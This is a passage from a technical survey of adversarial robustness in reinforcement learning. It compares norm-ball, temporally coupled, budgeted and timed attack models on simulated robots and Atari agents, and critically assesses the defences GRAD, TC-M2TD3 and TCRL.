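Early papers used norm balls, which gave later authors a reason to do the same. Oikarinen and colleagues say they study norm-bounded attacks because many existing papers do, and use the ℓ∞ norm in their experiments to compare their method with earlier ones. Using the same ε makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking of methods may hold only at that value. Their HalfCheetah results under the MAD attack are an example. They trained both defended agents for ε = 0.15.

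| HalfCheetah agent | No attack | ε = 0.0375 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| Radial-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |
| SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |

At ε = 0.075 the ordinary agent comes first and SA-PPO last. At 0.15 the order is reversed, although the gap between the two defended agents is small. On these figures, an engineer whose sensors never err by more than 0.075 would do better with the undefended agent, at least against this attack. A benchmark that reported only 0.15 would rank that agent last.

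### What a guarantee over the ball covers

Let N_ε contain every attacker whose perturbations never exceed ε, and let N′ be any narrower group inside it. For every policy π,

minimum of J(π, ν) over N_ε ≤ minimum of J(π, ν) over N′.

The inequality holds because N_ε contains every attacker in N′, so the minimum on the left already covers them. Suppose someone proves that no ε-admissible attacker can push a hopper's return below 1,500. That floor also holds for a sensor with a constant offset of up to ε, for random noise within the ball and for an attacker that strikes only ten times. A designer who does not know which of these the robot will face can rely on this one guarantee.

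The floor may be far too low for the attackers that matter. In the two-step task it was 0, while the true figure for the linked adversary was 5.1. Training to maximise the floor can also select the wrong policy. Suppose policy A gets a return of 2,800 under any constant sensor offset but only 900 under arbitrary perturbations, while policy B gets 1,500 under both. Training against the full ball favours B, even if constant offsets are the only faults that occur.

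*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this kind of excessive caution in a grid world with a single rewarding goal and several cells that end the episode with a reward of −1. The adversary alters the agent's movements, choosing independently for each state and action. When the set of permitted changes is fairly large, the standard robust method produces an agent that avoids the path to the goal. One response is to use time-constrained robust MDPs, which restrict how disturbances vary over time.

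Li, Panda and Xiang trained agents to maximize average return while penalizing variation in returns. They found that a moderate penalty generally raised the certified lower bound, particularly for large perturbation budgets, but a stronger one eventually reduced it because the policies became too conservative.

The coverage argument also requires the true minimum over the ball, which experiments on neural networks rarely provide. The quantities that researchers can actually obtain lie on either side of it:

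certified lower bound ≤ true worst-case return ≤ return under the strongest attack found.

Only the certified bound guarantees a minimum level of performance. A search may miss the worst attack, so even a simple sensor offset within the per-step limit might do more damage than any attack it found. Adversarial training has the same weakness, because the agent learns only from the attacks the search finds.

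Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that returns sometimes rose when they strengthened an attack, although many of these rises were small compared with the statistical error. A true worst-case return cannot rise with ε. They attribute the rises to attacks that merely change the agent's action, occasionally to a better one.

The guarantees cover only perturbations within the ε-ball. The SA-DQN agent with certified actions in Pong at ε = 1/255 lost almost every point under perturbations of up to 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that terms such as "certified defense" may sound more reassuring to non-experts than they should, since their method does not address changes in the environment.

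### One radius for every state

Even if a designer could choose the right average size for the ball, the same ε may be harmless for one reading and ruinous for another. Chen, Liu and Katz tested this on a Hopper agent trained with PPO. They added a constant to one reading at a time and averaged the return over 20 episodes. Without any added error, the agent's average return was 3,548.

| Constant added | Torso height | Torso angle | Torso angular velocity | Foot joint velocity |
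|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,283 | 3,581 | 3,476 | 3,580 |
| 0.2 | 2,169 | 3,576 | 3,396 | 2,966 |
| 0.3 | 1,501 | 3,469 | 1,627 | 2,524 |
| 0.4 | 1,094 | 3,584 | 415 | 1,744 |

An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle made no noticeable difference, while the same error in its angular velocity reduced the agent's return by 88 per cent. The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs, since a robot about to fall can withstand less error than a stable one.

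Chen and colleagues propose fixing the tolerated loss instead of the radius. For a given policy, their method searches for the largest set of perturbations that reduces discounted return by no more than a chosen amount. Each reading gets its own radius in each state. An exact solution would require knowing which states the agent visits under every possible attack, so the method estimates how quickly an error in each reading leads to worse actions and gives the more sensitive readings smaller radii. This is an approximation, so the actual loss can exceed the chosen amount.

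A set built this way describes the policy more than the attacker. Its radii are small for a fragile policy and large for a sturdy one, so both may lose about the same return. The radii then become the measure of robustness, and an engineer can compare them with the known errors of each sensor.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks*, from January 2026, also varies the radius, but to keep the task learnable during training. Its main example is a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover from an attack that removes almost all the information in its observations, but the same attack makes crossing the bridge virtually impossible. Training should teach the agent to take another route if there is one. If the bridge is the only route, the attack has to be weak enough for some policy to cross.

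The method sets a floor for every state and action. Let V₀ be the best value that any policy can achieve without an attack, and V₁ the best that any policy can achieve against the strongest attack in the ball. For a chosen fraction ρ, an attack is permissible only if some policy adapted to it can still achieve

V₁ + ρ(V₀ − V₁).

If V₀ is 300, V₁ is 50 and ρ is 0.6, the floor is 200. A large perturbation may satisfy this condition on open ground, but only a small one will on the bridge.

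These values are unknown for a robot with a neural network, so a second network learns to predict the return for different attack sizes. At each step, the program checks 40 sizes, starting from the maximum, each a quarter smaller than the last. It finds the largest size that preserves enough of the predicted return, then draws the actual size at random from a distribution that lies mostly below that size. A gradient attack determines the direction of the perturbation.

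The experiments continued the training of an already trained HalfCheetah agent under ℓ2-limited attacks on its observations. Agents trained at one constant radius withstood attacks of that size but coped poorly with much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the radius at random during training protected against a wider range of attack sizes. The agent trained with ρ = 0.6 did better still, both at every attack size tested and without an attack.

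The evidence is limited to one simulated robot, three training runs per setting and gradient attacks that do not plan ahead. Each test also returned to the usual assumption by applying a perturbation of constant size at every step.

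## Perturbations that cannot change abruptly from one step to the next

Definition 3.1 allows wind to blow at full strength to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. Each step of the simulated hopper lasts 0.008 seconds, so an admissible disturbance could reverse 125 times a second. Liang and colleagues object that real wind will probably blow in much the same direction a moment later. They argue that an agent prepared for such reversals may be needlessly cautious.

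### A limit on the change

Their Definition 3.2 adds a second limit, ε̄, on how far the perturbation may move between consecutive steps. For a state adversary, the condition is

‖(sₜ − s̃ₜ) − (sₜ₊₁ − s̃ₜ₊₁)‖ ≤ ε̄.

Each bracket is a perturbation with its sign reversed, so this is the same as ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄. The condition for an action adversary has a and ã in place of s and s̃. Liang and colleagues call an attacker temporally coupled if it satisfies both definitions. At each step, it may choose any perturbation that is no larger than ε and lies within ε̄ of the previous one. The limit ε is necessary because an attacker bound only by ε̄ could enlarge its perturbation by up to ε̄ at every step indefinitely.

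The new limit has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε. No two points in a ball of radius ε are further apart than its diameter:

‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ‖pₜ₊₁‖ + ‖pₜ‖ ≤ 2ε.

Liang and colleagues therefore describe their model as a generalisation of the ordinary one. Any smaller value of ε̄ restricts the attacker. At ε̄ = ε/5, their usual setting, an attacker needs ten steps to move the error in a reading from +ε to −ε. At ε̄ = 0 the perturbation cannot change, so the attacker can apply only constant sensor offsets and steady forces.

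Definition 3.2 does not restrict the first perturbation, so experimenters must state whether the attacker starts at zero. Because ε̄ limits the change per time step, a designer who halves the step must also halve ε̄, or the wind will be able to turn twice as fast.

A limit on how much a perturbation can change between steps suits wind, wear and slowly drifting sensors, but not a loose connector or an attacker who can rewrite sensor data in software and reverse an error at will. Liang and colleagues set ε̄ by checking which values produced strong attacks, not by measuring wind or drift.

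### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

How much the new limit weakens an attacker depends on the system under attack. Suppose a cart is meant to stay on a mark but cannot observe its position, and an attacker adds an error to its velocity at every step. With velocity in metres per step, the cart's distance from the mark is the sum of the errors. Let ε = 0.05 and ε̄ = 0.01, and let the coupled attacker start from zero.

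A constant push of 0.05 moves the cart 100 × 0.05 = 5.0 metres in 100 steps. The coupled attacker has to build up to that strength, so its first four errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, which sum to 0.10. The remaining 96 are 0.05 each, so the cart moves 0.10 + 4.80 = 4.9 metres. An attacker that alternates between +0.05 and −0.05 returns the cart to the mark every second step and never moves it more than 0.05 metres away.

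The coupling limit weakens the strongest attacker by only 2 per cent here, because the sudden reversals it forbids would not have helped the attacker. Liang and colleagues have a similar intuition that a persistent push to one side is harder for a walking robot to withstand than pushes that alternate between left and right.

The opposite is true in a system that overcorrects. Suppose an existing error changes sign at every step before the new perturbation is added. A constant perturbation then cancels itself every second step, while an alternating one enlarges the error each time. The coupled attacker can still alternate, but only between +0.005 and −0.005.

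| Attack over 100 steps | Cart whose errors add up | System whose errors change sign |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push of 0.05 | 5.0 | never more than 0.05 |
| Alternating push of 0.05 | never more than 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Strongest coupled attack | 4.9 | 0.5 |

A small ε̄ therefore eliminates most of the danger to a machine that is vulnerable to rapid shaking, but very little for one that drifts.

### GRAD: training populations against each other

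Liang and colleagues designed a training method, GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense), that works with either limit. It treats training as a game in which the adversary gains whatever the agent loses. It aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. GRAD adapts an existing algorithm for large games, Policy Space Response Oracles, and keeps a population of policies for each side.

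1. The program runs every agent against every adversary and records the average returns in a table.
2. It computes an equilibrium of the game in that table, which gives each agent and each adversary a probability of being used.
3. It trains a new agent against adversaries drawn with those probabilities, and adds it to the population.
4. It trains a new adversary against agents drawn in the same way, and adds that too.
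5. It repeats the process until new policies bring almost no improvement.

In a hypothetical example, one agent earns a return of 3,000 against an adversary that pushes left and 1,000 against one that pushes right, and a second agent does the reverse. At the equilibrium, both sides pick each of their policies half the time, and the average return is 2,000. The next agent trains against both adversaries equally often. If it learns to earn 2,600 against either, it replaces the first two agents in the equilibrium, and the next adversary trains to lower its return.

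ATLA, the alternating method, trains one agent against one adversary, so the agent can lose its resistance to an earlier adversary as it adapts to the latest one. Liang, Sun and colleagues also argued, in the first version of *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023), that ATLA trains each side too briefly in each round to find its best response to the other.

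GRAD provably reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed maximum length, the agent has finitely many actions and each round of training comes close to a best response. Until then, every round must add a deterministic policy that neither population contains yet. Only finitely many exist, but even ten states and four actions allow about a million that depend only on the state. The proof does not cover the hopper, whose torques can take any value between −1 and 1.

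### Five simulated robots

The experiments used Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, with the usual values of ε. In some of the smaller tasks, Liang and colleagues set ε̄ to ε/10 instead of ε/5, and found that this changed the trained agents' final performance by no more than 5 per cent. They trained ten agents for each configuration and reported the one with the median return under attack. They also trained attackers from scratch against each victim.

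The state attacks used PA-AD, with and without the coupling limit. Under coupled state attacks, GRAD's average return was 45 per cent higher than the strongest competing method's. Under action attacks on Humanoid, its lead was 17 per cent without the coupling limit and 40 per cent with it. When a coupled attacker could alter both observations and actions, GRAD led by at least 10 per cent in every task.

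In a further test, each new perturbation had to stay close to the average of the last ten instead of the last one. With the cart's limits of 0.05 and 0.01, an attacker would need 25 steps to reach full strength instead of five. The table gives the returns under this attack.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
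| WocaR | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better of the other two ranges from 5 per cent on HalfCheetah to 36 per cent on Humanoid.

The agents were less impressive when Liang and colleagues changed the robots themselves. Restricting HalfCheetah's back motor cut GRAD's return by 77 per cent, from 6,047 to 1,369. The best alternative, a method designed to handle errors in the simulator, scored 1,143. On Walker2d with a stiffer foot joint, the two methods were practically equal, at 4,204 and 4,129.

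GRAD's advantage may be partly due to longer training. Its agents trained for 10 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, and for 20 million steps on Ant and Humanoid, which took about 40 hours. The ATLA agents trained for 2 million or 10 million steps, depending on the difficulty of the task. Liang and colleagues do not report a comparison with equal training, so it is unclear how much the populations contributed.

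GRAD also trained against coupled attackers, which helps in a test with coupled attackers. The standard versions of PA-ATLA and WocaR do not, so Liang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by including a version of PA-ATLA trained against coupled PA-AD. The type of attack seen in training cannot explain GRAD's lead over that version, but the number of steps might. The type of attack seen in training also cannot explain GRAD's lead under standard attacks.

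### A smaller set of attacks that did more damage

Every coupled attacker is also ε-admissible, so the strongest ε-admissible attacker must do at least as much damage as the strongest coupled one. Liang and colleagues found the opposite when they tested a WocaR agent against coupled attackers with different values of ε̄. The attack worked well at ε̄ = 0.02, but the agent's return rose as the limit became looser.

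The attackers with looser limits had therefore failed to find the strongest attack in the ball. This conclusion does not depend on how long GRAD and its competitors trained, because it comes from comparing attacks on one kind of victim.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the tighter limit helps because it leaves the attacker a smaller space to search. With eleven readings, an ℓ∞ limit and ε̄ = ε/5, the attacker chooses at each step from a box with at most one 49-millionth of the volume of the full ball. If strong attacks are persistent, most of the perturbations the limit removes would not help the attacker.

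How a learning attacker explores may also matter. On the cart whose errors add up, an attacker that picks +0.05 or −0.05 at random at every step typically moves the cart about 0.5 metres in 100 steps, because most of its pushes cancel. An attacker that instead raises or lowers its last error by 0.01 at random, staying between −0.05 and 0.05, typically moves the cart about 1.8 metres. So a coupled attacker that learns by trial and error comes across harmful pushes sooner, even before it has learned anything.

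More recent work also suggests that attacks within the ordinary ball could be improved. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the usual ℓ2 limit at each step but trained a transformer, a type of network suited to sequences, to take earlier states and perturbations into account. It did about 3 per cent better than previous attacks that plan for future rewards. This gain is small, and the attacker also differed from its predecessors in other ways, including a learned estimate of how much each perturbation would reduce later rewards.

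An evaluator who wants the worst-case return over the ball should therefore run both coupled and unrestricted attackers and keep the lowest return.

The puzzle is also a reason to separate two complaints that Liang and colleagues make about training against the ball. The first is that it makes agents too cautious, which could be true even if the training were perfect. The second is that it leaves agents vulnerable to coupled attacks. But the ball contains those attacks, so if one lowers the return below the supposed worst case, the training or testing missed an attack.

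### Adding the last perturbation to the state

A coupling limit breaks rectangularity because the attacker's options depend on what it did one step earlier. Suppose the hopper is about to land, and the most harmful false report would misstate its lean by 0.05 radians. With ε = 0.05 and ε̄ = 0.01, an attacker whose last error was 0.04 can make that report, but one whose last error was zero can misstate the lean by at most 0.01. The victim's expected return therefore differs between the two cases even though the robot is in the same state, so a Bellman equation that assigns one value to each state s cannot describe both.

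The remedy is to count the last perturbation as part of the state. The attacker's move is then the change, b, that it makes to this perturbation:

V(s, p) = min over b of the expected value of [R + γV(s′, p + b)],

where ‖b‖ ≤ ε̄ and ‖p + b‖ ≤ ε. For a state adversary, the victim acts on the observation s + p + b. The attacker's choice for one pair (s, p) no longer restricts its choice for any other pair, so a program can again solve one step at a time. Near the landing, V(s, 0.04) is lower than V(s, 0). The equation passes this difference back to earlier steps, and the attacker learns to start building up its error while the hopper is still in the air.

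The growth in the number of states is a larger problem. If one reading can be wrong by −0.05, −0.04 and so on up to 0.05, there are eleven possible perturbations, which means eleven times as many states. The attacker has at most three moves from each, since it can raise the error, lower it or leave it alone. If all eleven of the hopper's readings can be wrong this way, the number of states grows by a factor of 11¹¹, or about 285 billion. A neural network doesn't have to list these states and needs only eleven extra inputs.

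This works because a single perturbation summarises everything in the past that restricts the attacker. Many other links between states have no such summary. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* that even approximate policy evaluation is generally NP-hard in such cases, although they identify a class of norm-bounded sets that avoids this difficulty.

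For a fixed victim, only the attacker has to know p. Training the best victim is harder, because the victim would also benefit from knowing p but usually cannot observe it. A victim that remembers recent steps may be able to estimate a slowly changing error and correct for it, but it has much less to learn from when the error can jump anywhere in the ball.

### Robots whose mass and friction change slowly

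Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, applied the same idea to changes in the environment. Their adversary controls a list of physical parameters, ψ, such as the mass and rod length of a pendulum. Standard robust methods let it choose new values at every step, as if the pendulum could double in weight and halve again a moment later. The time-constrained version requires

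‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L,

which is Definition 3.2 with physical parameters in place of perturbations. The state becomes the pair (s, ψ), and Zouitine and colleagues prove that the resulting Bellman operators are contractions, so repeated sweeps converge as they do for the SA-MDP.

The guarantee for the best policy requires the agent to observe ψ. Otherwise there may be no optimal policy that depends on s alone, and the calculation may not converge. Zouitine and colleagues consider it more realistic that the agent does not observe ψ, so they trained three kinds of agent. "Oracle" agents observe ψ, "stacked" agents observe the previous state and action, from which they may be able to infer ψ, and plain agents observe only the current state.

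They tested these agents on five simulated robots, each with three adjustable parameters. For Hopper, these were ground friction, torso mass and thigh mass. They rescaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set L = 0.001, so a parameter needed a full episode of 1,000 steps to cross its range.

Their method can be added to existing robust algorithms, including M2TD3, whose adversary may change the parameters abruptly. The next table gives scores averaged over the five robots, scaled so that TD3 without robust training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. "TC" marks time-constrained training. Domain randomisation trains an agent on randomly chosen parameters, with no adversary. In the last column, the parameters stay fixed throughout each episode, and the score is for the worst of 1,000 parameter combinations.

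| Agent | Observes | Adversary with slow changes | Worst fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | state | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | state | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | state | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| TC-M2TD3 | state | 2.90 | 1.02 |
| Stacked-TC-M2TD3 | state, previous state and action | 2.10 | 0.58 |
| Oracle M2TD3 | state and parameters | 1.39 | 1.31 |
| Oracle-TC-M2TD3 | state and parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 |

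These results support the complaint about excessive caution. Against slow changes, M2TD3 did worse than domain randomisation, which does not optimise for the worst case. The two oracle agents in the table receive the same information, but against slow changes, the one trained for them scored more than twice as high as the other.

The scale makes the improvement look larger than it is. A score of 2.90 means that TC-M2TD3 improved on TD3 by 2.9 times as much as M2TD3 did. Its returns were only 1.2 to 2.2 times those of M2TD3, depending on the robot.

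In the last column, Oracle-TC-M2TD3, which had the best score against slow changes, scored only 0.39 under the worst fixed parameters, although scores in this column varied widely between training runs. On Hopper, TC-M2TD3 earned 2,511 against the time-constrained adversary but only 333 under the worst fixed parameters. Parameters that never change also satisfy the limit L, so the "worst case" of 2,511 cannot be a minimum over all starting values of the parameters. With changes this slow, the starting values may matter more than what the adversary does afterwards.

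Zouitine and colleagues checked whether their adversaries had trained long enough. The victims' returns fell quickly and then levelled off, which they take as evidence that the adversaries had converged. But a search can also level off at an attack that is not the strongest, as the experiments with WocaR suggest. They also acknowledge that their method requires knowledge of ψ during training and may fail when a disturbance does not correspond to any of the chosen parameters.

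### TCRL: coupled attacks on safety

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao et al., 2026) extends coupled attacks to constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent must keep a safety cost below a threshold while it collects reward. In one example, an attacker takes over a warehouse robot's indoor positioning signal and shifts it further and further in one direction until the robot drives into a hazardous area.

Their coupling limit changes over time:

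ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖, with ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε̄ₜ.

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the limit rises. Xu and colleagues want attacks to be able to intensify, but their formula never lets the limit fall. Each step at full strength raises it by αε, so it reaches 2ε after at most 2/α such steps, or 20 if α is 0.1. After that, the attacker can reverse its perturbation at any step, and the model reduces to the ordinary ε-ball.

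One of the defence's two parts is a network that estimates the highest cost an attacker could cause. It uses WocaR's equation with cost in place of reward and a maximum in place of the minimum. However, the paper's formula for training the network still has a minimum, which would estimate the lowest cost instead. The equation omits the previous perturbation, so the estimate takes the worst case over the whole ball at every step and may overstate the cost that coupled attackers can cause.

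The other part restricts the agent's rewards during training. It limits both the correlation between rewards at different steps and how quickly their distribution can change. Xu and colleagues reason that this makes it harder for an attacker to predict rewards from past ones. However, the coupled attacker in their tests chooses its target actions using estimates of future reward and cost, so it is unclear whether less predictable rewards would hinder it.

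The TCRL experiments used a simulated ball and a simulated car, each on two tasks. In Circle, the robot follows a circular path around a hazard. In Run, it moves as fast as it can without crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. The table compares TCRL with ADV-PPOL, which was trained against an attacker that maximises cost and has no coupling limit. ADV-PPOL had the lowest cost of the three alternatives in most of the tests. All attackers had the same per-step budget.

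| Task | Agent | Reward, no attack | Reward, coupled attack | Cost, coupled attack | Cost, cost-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | ADV-PPOL | 559 | 522 | 25.32 | 8.58 |
| Ball-Circle | TCRL | 669 | 709 | 3.84 | 15.56 |
| Ball-Run | ADV-PPOL | 1,008 | 962 | 29.32 | 4.58 |
| Ball-Run | TCRL | 1,032 | 1,155 | 1.56 | 6.62 |
| Car-Circle | ADV-PPOL | 154 | 116 | 2.80 | 2.74 |
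| Car-Circle | TCRL | 161 | 177 | 2.38 | 7.58 |
| Car-Run | ADV-PPOL | 762 | 598 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Car-Run | TCRL | 760 | 900 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Xu and colleagues' main result is that TCRL reduces safety cost under coupled attack "by up to 190.77 times". The figure comes from Car-Run, where TCRL's cost was 0.18 and the weakest alternative, an agent trained with random noise, had a cost of 34.52. ADV-PPOL's cost on the same task was 0.36, and its difference from TCRL's is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. TCRL's advantage under coupled attack is much clearer in the two tasks with the ball.

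When Xu and colleagues removed the cost network, the cost under coupled attack rose in all four tasks. In Ball-Run, for example, it rose from 1.56 to 27.60. Removing the constraints on rewards lowered the reward in all four tasks. It also reduced the cost to zero in Ball-Circle and Car-Run, so in those two tasks the constraints raised the reward but made the agent less safe.

The coupled attacker looks weak against TCRL. It aims to lower the agent's reward and raise its cost, with less weight on cost than on reward. Yet in every task TCRL earned more reward under attack than without it, and the increase in cost was too small to offset this in the attacker's objective. In Car-Run, for example, the attack raised the reward from 760 to 900 and the cost from zero to only 0.18. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to TCRL's caution, which gives up some reward for safety when there is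 no attack but helps the agent under attack. That may describe the agent correctly, but the attacker did not find the worst case, because it would have done better on its own objective by leaving the observations unchanged, which the coupling limit always permits.

TCRL's cost was three to four times as high under the cost-maximising attacker, which may change its perturbation freely, as under the coupled one. Xu and colleagues also tried random perturbations and the MAD attack. TCRL's highest cost across the four attacks was lower than ADV-PPOL's with the ball but higher with the car.

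## Limits on total effort, timing and access

A limit on how fast a perturbation can change suits disturbances with inertia, but some attackers may have limited energy, few chances to interfere, or access to only one sensor. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) suggest that a budget may represent the energy needed to influence a motor or the amount of interference that would go unnoticed.

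### A budget for the whole episode

A total budget B limits the combined size of all perturbations in an episode. In the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squared sizes may not exceed B, which is also the condition in the certificate of Li, Panda and Xiang.

An attacker that adds a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps has a total of 0.075 × √1,000, or about 2.37. If B is 2.37 and there is no per-step limit, the attacker can also do nothing for 999 steps and then spend everything at once, on a perturbation about 32 times the per-step limit. (The hopper's customary limit of 0.075 is an ℓ∞ radius, which allows an ℓ2 size of 0.249 per step and a total of about 7.9.)

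An attacker does not always do more damage by saving its budget for one large perturbation. The cart's velocity errors add up, so a single error of 2.37 moves it 2.37 metres, while 1,000 errors of 0.075, which use the same ℓ2 budget, move it 75 metres. Small perturbations use little of an ℓ2 budget because the formula squares them. A walking robot that falls after one badly wrong reading, however, is more vulnerable to an attacker that saves its budget. If B instead limits the plain sum of the sizes, 1,000 perturbations of 0.075 use 75, and an attacker that saves its budget can make a single change 1,000 times the per-step limit.

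A total budget links every step to every other, so the admissible set is not rectangular. The unspent budget, b, nevertheless summarises everything in the past that restricts the attacker. Adding b to the state makes it possible to solve one step at a time again, as adding the last perturbation did for coupled attackers:

V(s, b) = min over ‖p‖ ≤ b of the expected value of [R + γV(s′, √(b² − ‖p‖²))].

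An attacker with a remaining budget of 0.5 that uses 0.3 has 0.4 left, because 0.5² − 0.3² = 0.4². If the budget limited the sum of the perturbation sizes rather than the sum of their squares, it would have 0.2 left. If a per-step limit also applies, the perturbation p must satisfy ‖p‖ ≤ ε as well. In the equation, the attacker weighs the harm it can do now against the harm the same budget could do later.

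Tracking the budget b adds far fewer states than remembering a perturbation, because b is a single number however many readings there are. Dividing the budget into 100 levels multiplies the number of states by 100, while a coupled attack on the hopper's eleven readings multiplies it by 285 billion.

### Spending ahead on Lunar Lander

Lee and colleagues compared two attackers that alter actions. The myopic attacker may make a change of size b at every step and chooses each change as if it were the last. The look-ahead attacker has a budget B to divide among the next H steps.

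1. It runs a copy of the victim and the environment H steps ahead.
2. At each simulated step, it uses a gradient to find a harmful change to the action.
3. It shrinks these changes until they fit the budget, which leaves more for the steps where the gradient called for a larger change.
4. It applies the first change to the real victim, subtracts its size from the budget and plans again for the remaining steps.

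After H steps the budget is restored. To give both attackers the same resources, Lee and colleagues set b = B/H.

The experiments ran ten episodes per setting on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with two engine commands. With a total budget of B = 3 over H = 5 steps, the myopic attacker could change the action by 0.6 at every step, but only the look-ahead attacker lowered the reward. With B = 5, the myopic attack had a clearer effect, but the look-ahead attack did far more damage. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened the attacks. Looking ahead also helped less at high budgets, where both attacks approached the most damage they could do.

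The look-ahead attack mostly altered the up–down command. In one episode it stopped altering the sideways command after about 270 steps, by which time pushing the craft sideways could no longer lower the reward. The craft had touched down, but the attack made it take off again and hover, burning fuel until the episode ended.

These experiments show that timing matters, but the attacker planned poorly by later standards. In the pseudocode, the simulated victim takes its ordinary actions, so the forecast omits the effects of the attacker's own earlier changes. The attacker can therefore find good moments to strike but cannot use one change to set up the next. The adversaries that researchers began to train by reinforcement learning in 2021 can set up later changes this way, although they usually have a fixed limit per step. The look-ahead attack also needs a copy of the environment, which the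 program replayed from the start of the episode at every step.

### Choosing when to attack

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) limited the number of steps at which the attacker may act, reasoning that attacking every frame is easier to detect and mostly wasted. In Pong, a perturbed frame makes no difference while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can make the agent miss when the ball is close.

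An episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible attack schedules, so Lin and colleagues used a simple rule. The attacker acts only when the gap between the probabilities of the victim's most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold. If the victim would move up with probability 0.90 and down with probability 0.02, the gap is 0.88, so the choice probably matters. If all actions are equally likely, the gap is zero. When the attacker acts, it looks for a perturbation that makes the victim take its least preferred action.

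In five Atari games, this attack did as much damage on average as attacking every step, although it acted at only a quarter of them. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, found something similar in Pong using a different signal to time the attacks, the victim's own estimate of its future reward. Attacking only when this estimate was high took about 120 perturbations per episode and was very effective, while attacking every tenth frame took about 125 and did little. But computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing one for every frame, so an attacker with limited computing time can still perturb every frame.

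More recent results are less favourable to simple timing rules. He and colleagues tested three attacks that select their moments in tasks with discrete actions, and all three did worse than FGSM, the plain gradient attack. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding the critical states. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later, more elaborate timed attack on teams of agents. The attack can begin only a set number of times per episode. A transformer predicts how much an attack starting at each of the next 20 steps would reduce the team's expected return, and attacks are more likely to start at the steps with the largest predicted loss.

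A certificate for the ε-ball also covers an attacker that stays within the ball and perturbs only a quarter of the steps. The limit on timing matters when the attacker can act only rarely but can make larger changes than a small ball allows.

### Lightning does not strike twice

Robust MDP theory included a model of rare, large disturbances before anyone attacked a deep reinforcement learning agent. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) allow the environment to deviate from its normal behaviour in at most D steps. Each deviation can be as bad as a given set permits. They argue the usual rectangular model is too cautious because it assumes everything goes wrong at the same time.

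The state now needs a counter, d, for the deviations that remain. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the best worst-case value is

V(s, d) = max over a of min { normal outcome with d left, worst deviation with d − 1 left },

where each outcome is the expected value of the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. When d reaches zero, only the normal outcome remains. For a victim with a fixed policy, the maximum over actions drops out.

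In Cliff Walking, the best policy depends on D. The grid has four rows and twelve columns, with the cliff along the bottom. Suppose the attacker may replace up to D of the player's moves with a step down. The table gives the worst-case return for three routes.

| Forced steps allowed | Directly above the cliff | One row higher | Top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 | −15 | −17 |
| 1 | −124 | −17 | −19 |
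| 2 | −235 | −128 | −21 |

On the lowest route, the attacker waits until the player reaches the last cell above the cliff, so the player has already spent 11 moves when it falls. The player then loses another 100 in reward and needs 13 more moves from the start to reach the goal. Each extra step the attacker can force makes it worthwhile for the player to take a route one row higher, but with a third forced step the attacker could push the player off the cliff even from the top row. The PR-MDP does not capture this waiting because its takeovers are random.

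The counter also simplifies the scheduling problem that Lin and colleagues considered too hard to solve exactly. The number of schedules doubles with every step, but the recursion evaluates each state only once per step and counter value. An Atari game has too many states to list, but a trained attacker could receive the number of attacks it has left as an extra input.

Mannor and colleagues offer a way to choose D from data. If deviations occur independently with known probabilities, a formula gives a limit that the number of deviations will rarely exceed. For 1,000 steps that each go wrong with probability 0.01, the average is 10 deviations, and the formula gives a limit of 21 that holds with probability 0.99. Planning for 21 deviations is much less pessimistic than planning for 1,000. The calculation suits random faults but not attacks, because an attacker's interventions are not independent.

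The model requires the victim to know how many deviations have already happened. Grand-Clément points out that a victim normally sees only the next state, not the probabilities that produced it. It can recognise a deviation if the new state would have been impossible without one. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter whose pilot can see a storm.

The recursion also requires the adversary to choose as the episode proceeds. If the adversary must instead choose in advance up to D states whose behaviour will deviate, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when each state's possible behaviours form a line segment. The problem is tractable if only the rewards can deviate.

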